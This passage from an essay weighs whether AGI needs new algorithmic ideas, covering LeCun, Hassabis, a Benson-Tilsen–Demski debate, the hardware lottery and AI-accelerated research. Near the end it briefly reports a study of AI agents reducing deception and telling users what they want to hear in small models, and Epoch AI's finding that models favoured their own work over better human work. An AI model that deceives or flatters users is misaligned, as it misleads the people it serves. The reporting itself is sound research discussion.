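That is roughly as much data as all the text used to train a large language model. The comparison overstates the value of sight, because one moment usually looks much like the next, and blind children learn to talk and reason without seeing. LeCun wants networks to learn from video by predicting a simplified description of what comes next that leaves out unpredictable details, such as how each leaf on a tree will move. Meta's V-JEPA 2 (2025) works this way. After training on over a million hours of video and 62 hours of robot recordings, it could direct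 a robot arm to pick up and place unfamiliar objects, with a success rate of 65% to 80%.

LeCun has also argued that writing one token at a time is bound to fail on long tasks. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer off course, an answer of n tokens stays correct with probability (1 − e)^n. With e at 0.1%, about 37% of 1,000-token answers would be correct, but only about one in 22,000 answers of 10,000 tokens. The formula holds only if a model can never recover from a mistake. Reasoning models often notice mistakes and go back to fix them, and they have produced long correct proofs, which they could hardly ever do if the formula applied to them.

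Hassabis is the most optimistic of the four. In December 2025 he said companies should push scaling as far as it will go, because it would be at least a key part of AGI and might be all of it. He still suspected AGI would need one or two more breakthroughs, and he has named continual learning, long-term planning and memory as weaknesses of current systems. In May 2026 he thought AGI could arrive within four years. Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026) links this forecast to his growing confidence that the industry has found the right technical approach.

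All four still work with trained neural networks. They doubt the current approach to different degrees, but none thinks progress requires abandoning deep learning. Sutton and LeCun come closest to the direction claim, since they expect that language models in particular are not on the main path to general intelligence.

### A debate about missing algorithms

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen has a more general reason for doubt, which he defended against Abram Demski in 2025 in *Do confident short timelines make sense?* Both have worked as researchers at MIRI. Benson-Tilsen is the participant who argued that children mostly form the concept of a chair for themselves. His wider argument runs roughly as follows:

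1. General intelligence probably requires several ideas about algorithms. Evolution found them through a very long search with very good feedback.
2. A computer does not contain these ideas by default, just as a pile of steel isn't a bridge.
3. There is no strong evidence that people have found most of them.
4. People should therefore be very unsure when AGI will arrive, and give a lot of weight to dates far in the future.

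Both were forecasting a general intelligence that could rapidly improve itself. Demski gave it a better than even chance of arriving by about 2030, while Benson-Tilsen gave the leading companies' work less than a 4% chance of producing it by then. Benson-Tilsen called such a system AGI, but Demski preferred to call it superintelligence and to use "AGI" for the fairly general models that already existed.

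Demski observed that GPT-2 wrote like a child in middle school, GPT-4 like an undergraduate and Claude 3 Opus like a graduate student. He thought it would be an odd coincidence if progress stopped just at human level. Benson-Tilsen answered that it would be no coincidence, because the models learn from human writing. Demski accepted this but argued that developers had already raised the limit twice. A model trained only to predict text can at best match what people write. Training on human ratings raises the limit to what people can recognise as good, and training on automatic checks raises it further. If developers made two such changes in about four years, he saw no reason why they shouldn't make more.

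An audience member at an earlier discussion compared this to whack-a-mole. Demski could propose a fix for each weakness of language models, but he should expect others that nobody had noticed yet. Demski replied that AI developers can keep fixing weaknesses for as long as they like. A missed problem may be fatal for people trying to make a superintelligence safe, but people trying to make AI more capable can try again. He added that models needn't overcome every weakness, as long as they become good enough at AI research to help with the rest.

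The two also disagreed about how to interpret experiments. Demski cited one in which a model trained on a function's inputs and outputs could sometimes write the function's code, which it had never seen. He took this as a sign of some ability to form new ideas, but Benson-Tilsen thought the model had only attached a label to a concept it already had. Demski also cited the BabyLM Challenge, in which transformers reached roughly GPT-2's level after training on about as many words as a child hears. Benson-Tilsen pointed out that GPT-2 was much worse than current models, so this hardly showed that networks could learn as efficiently as people.

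Benson-Tilsen thought the most important missing ingredient was the process of discovery. Published proofs leave it out, so a model that learns from them doesn't learn how mathematicians found them. This is a good point about pretraining, but it applies less to reinforcement learning. When a model gets only a problem and a check on its answer, it has to find the solution itself, and training reinforces whatever process worked.

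Later events also count against a premise that both of them accepted, that models do badly on truly new problems. Demski had found that when he asked a model to prove a new theorem, the proof usually contained a basic error, and that in newer models' proofs the error was only harder to spot. The models of 2026 have proved many theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades.

When a model does something impressive, people conclude that it is more general than they thought. Benson-Tilsen had already argued that they should also conclude that the task needed less general intelligence than they thought. Demski partly agreed, because he had expected fluent conversation to come with much more understanding than it did. But this argument can be made whatever models achieve, unless somebody names in advance a task that does need general intelligence. Hassabis has suggested such a test,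 in which a model trained only on what people knew in 1911 would have to come up with general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915.

### How long would a new idea take?

Scott Alexander argued in 2026 that AGI isn't necessarily decades away, even if it needs a new idea. As long as scaling works, companies have little reason to look for anything else. If it stopped working, they would all put their researchers, money and chips into finding a replacement at about the same time.

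Researchers at Google DeepMind, including Legg and Hutter, expect something similar. Their paper *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026) distinguishes evolutions of the current approach from paradigm shifts. Evolutions are additions that large groups of researchers are already working on, such as continual learning, working memory and training agents in interactive environments. Paradigm shifts are bigger changes, such as entirely new architectures or ways of training. Genewein and colleagues think these are likely to come when evolutions stop helping.

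Genewein and colleagues also report a "relatively broad consensus" that the current approach is not enough for human-level AGI. The approach they mean is a transformer that learns from human text, goes through further training and then has fixed weights. They think AGI will need some of the evolutions but do not claim that it needs a paradigm shift, so the consensus they report is compatible with Hassabis's confidence. It may also be compatible with the AAAI result, since a respondent who expected evolutions to be enough could still have doubted that scaling would be.

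How quickly a large effort could find a new paradigm depends on whether ideas arrive in proportion to the work people put in. Suppose a new paradigm takes as much research as the field did from 2012 to 2026, and research grows by 25% a year. The field would do that much again in three years, because most of the earlier work was recent. If the paradigm took ten times as much research, the wait would be about 11 years, or about 43 years if research stopped growing. Growth could stop. Demski pointed out that investment in computing can't keep rising at the current rate much beyond 2030, and he thought the chance of superintelligence in any given year would fall sharply after that.

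Benson-Tilsen doubts that ideas work like this. In his view, most researchers never have an idea of the necessary kind, a lucky one has a single idea in a lifetime, and a genius has several. Such ideas come from long struggle with a problem, so ten times as much spare time does not produce ten times as many. The history of deep learning partly supports him, since few people were working on neural networks when Hinton and others made them work. But it also shows how much luck and hardware matter, because backpropagation existed for 26 years before computers were fast enough for it to beat other methods at image recognition.

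Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, gives a reason to think continual learning in particular will take more than an addition to language models. A person who works on a problem for months keeps learning. To imitate that person, a model with fixed weights would have to reproduce all this learning in its temporary activity, and Byrnes doubts that any amount of imitation can teach it to do that. If he is right, developers would have to build continual learning in from the start. Others think the obstacle is mostly commercial. Developers replace their models every few months, and customers who had trained their own copy on the job would have to start again with each new version.

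*From AGI to ASI* is mainly about what comes after AGI, and it describes four routes to superintelligence: more scale, paradigm shifts, large groups of cooperating AGIs, and AI that improves AI. The researchers think several of these could happen at once. AI that improves AI could also start before AGI, since a system doesn't have to be an AGI to help people look for a paradigm that leads to it.

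### Does deep learning crowd out the alternatives?

In June 2024 Chollet said that OpenAI had "set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years" (quoted in Afifi-Sabet, 2026, *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, TechRadar). He said OpenAI had led other companies to stop publishing their most advanced research, and that the excitement over language models had drawn attention and funding away from everything else. In 2025 Sutskever, who had helped to cause this, similarly complained that scaling had taken up so much of the field that there were now more companies than ideas.

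Nobody can check Chollet's estimate, because nobody knows what the field would have done without language models. OpenAI released its first reasoning model three months after he made it, and models of that type later solved the puzzles he had designed to be hard for deep learning. If this counts as progress towards AGI, OpenAI did much to make up for any delay it had caused. But Chollet could reply that a more varied field would have found the same idea sooner.

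*The Hardware Lottery* (2020), by the computer scientist Sara Hooker, who later sat on the Stanford panel, explains that an idea succeeds partly because it suits the chips and software of its time, so a worse idea can win. Neural networks were held back for decades because they need many simple calculations at once, and ordinary processors do them one after another. In 2012, Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores in a famous experiment to train a network that learned to recognise cats. A year later, another group achieved much the same with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

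Hinton's capsules may be a more recent example of an idea held back by the available tools. Two Google researchers, Paul Barham and Michael Isard, reported in 2019 that the operations capsules need ran very inefficiently on chips and software designed for ordinary neural networks. Capsules may have been a bad idea anyway, but researchers couldn't easily test them at a large scale to find out. A new chip takes years and tens of millions of dollars to develop, and few companies will pay for that before they know the idea works.

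There is also some evidence that the field has narrowed. Joel Klinger, Juan Mateos-Garcia and Konstantinos Stathoulopoulos, in *A Narrowing of AI Research?* (2020), used software to sort AI papers by topic and measured how varied they were. One of their measures adds up, over all pairs of topics,

p_i × p_j × d_ij,

where p_i and p_j are the two topics' shares of all papers and d_ij is how different the topics are. Suppose there are three topics that are all equally different, with d at 1. If each has a third of the papers, the total over all ordered pairs is 0.67. If one has 80% and the others 10% each, it falls to 0.34.

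They found that diversity had stopped growing. Papers with authors from companies covered a narrower range of topics than academic ones, concentrated on methods that need a lot of data and computation, and had more influence on other research. This was before the chatbot boom, which has probably increased the companies' influence further. Still, if the share of researchers working on alternatives stays at a tenth while the field grows fourfold, four times as many people will work on them, although they may find it harder to get attention or enough computing power.

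Investors in the AI boom also fund some of its critics. LeCun's company raised about $1 billion in its first big funding round in 2026, and Sutskever's has raised several billion. Investors probably would not have given them this much if language models had failed. AI programming tools could also weaken the hardware lottery by making it easier for a small group to get an unusual design running well on existing chips. Genewein and colleagues cite a case in which programmers used AI to translate 500,000 lines of code into another programming language in under two weeks.

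According to TechSpot, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who contributed to the AAAI report, criticised the vast investments in scaling for coming without comparable efforts to understand the results. Funding rival companies does not address this criticism. Interpretability research has grown since he made it, but spending on it remains tiny compared with the cost of data centres.

### Can AI systems find the missing ideas?

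Demski's case depends heavily on AI systems speeding up research, and they have begun to. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, OpenAI (2026) estimated that in October its agents completed without help 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They did best at monitoring training runs (79%) and much worse at writing the code that serves models to users (25%).

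The tasks were ones that researchers had chosen to hand over, which makes the trend harder to interpret. If researchers gave the agents harder work as the agents improved, the figures understate the improvement. If they learned which tasks to avoid, the figures overstate it. Even perfect success at such tasks would speed up only part of research. If agents do a share s of the work k times as fast, and the rest takes as long as before, the whole project goes faster by a factor of

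1/((1 − s) + s/k).

If agents make half of the work 10 times faster (s = 0.5, k = 10), research as a whole goes 1.8 times faster. If they do the same for 80% of the work, it goes 3.6 times faster. Benson-Tilsen thought that automation was unlikely to more than double the speed of the research that matters. By this arithmetic, he would be right if having and judging ideas takes up at least half of the work and agents cannot help with it.

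AI agents can already come up with useful ideas when they have a numerical measure of their progress. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents work as safety researchers at Anthropic. The agents looked for ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and telling users what they want to hear, in small open models. Their best methods worked better than ideas from 28 experienced researchers. Each of the ten failures came with a way to measure it, which is an important limit on the result.

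Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models propose changes to programs and a computer tests them, had similar success in 2025. It sped up one operation used in training Gemini, Google's main language model, and so cut the total training time by 1%. This speedup makes the current approach cheaper, but it isn't the kind of idea that Benson-Tilsen thinks is missing. It does free some computing time for people looking for one.

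Agents do worse when success is harder to measure. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI staff gave six models tasks from their own jobs and graded the results by hand against the standard they expect of employees. None of the models met that standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score about the same on Epoch AI's benchmark index. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble identifying the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

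These are serious weaknesses in a system that is supposed to find a new paradigm. A researcher who relies on a first attempt will rarely get far with an idea that initially looks bad, and one who can't tell which results matter may overlook a discovery. But Epoch AI tested only a few tasks from one organisation, and two of the Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. Epoch AI's standard was also high, since a model can be useful to a researcher without being good enough to replace one.

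*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested models' judgement directly by showing them 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asking which proposal in each pair experts thought was better. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. Random guessing would score at least 60% about 4% of the time, so the result is only weak evidence that the model has any judgement. When Sarah Wang repeated the test with three newer models in November 2026, two scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. The newer models were apparently no better at judging proposals, although they were much better at mathematics.

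Small differences in judgement compound over repeated choices. Suppose a company has eight proposals, one clearly the best, and picks a winner by comparing them in pairs over three rounds. A judge who is right in 77% of comparisons picks the best proposal 46% of the time. A judge who is right in 60% picks it 22% of the time, and one who tosses a coin picks it 12.5% of the time.

A company could make up for poor judgement by testing all eight proposals, as AlphaEvolve does with programs, provided each test takes little compute. But if Gundlach and colleagues are right, the most valuable ideas about architecture show most of their value only in large models. Agents could run thousands of small experiments and still discard an architecture as important as the transformer because it looked no better than the rest. Somebody would have to decide which few ideas to test at large scale, and so far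 people are better at that than models are.
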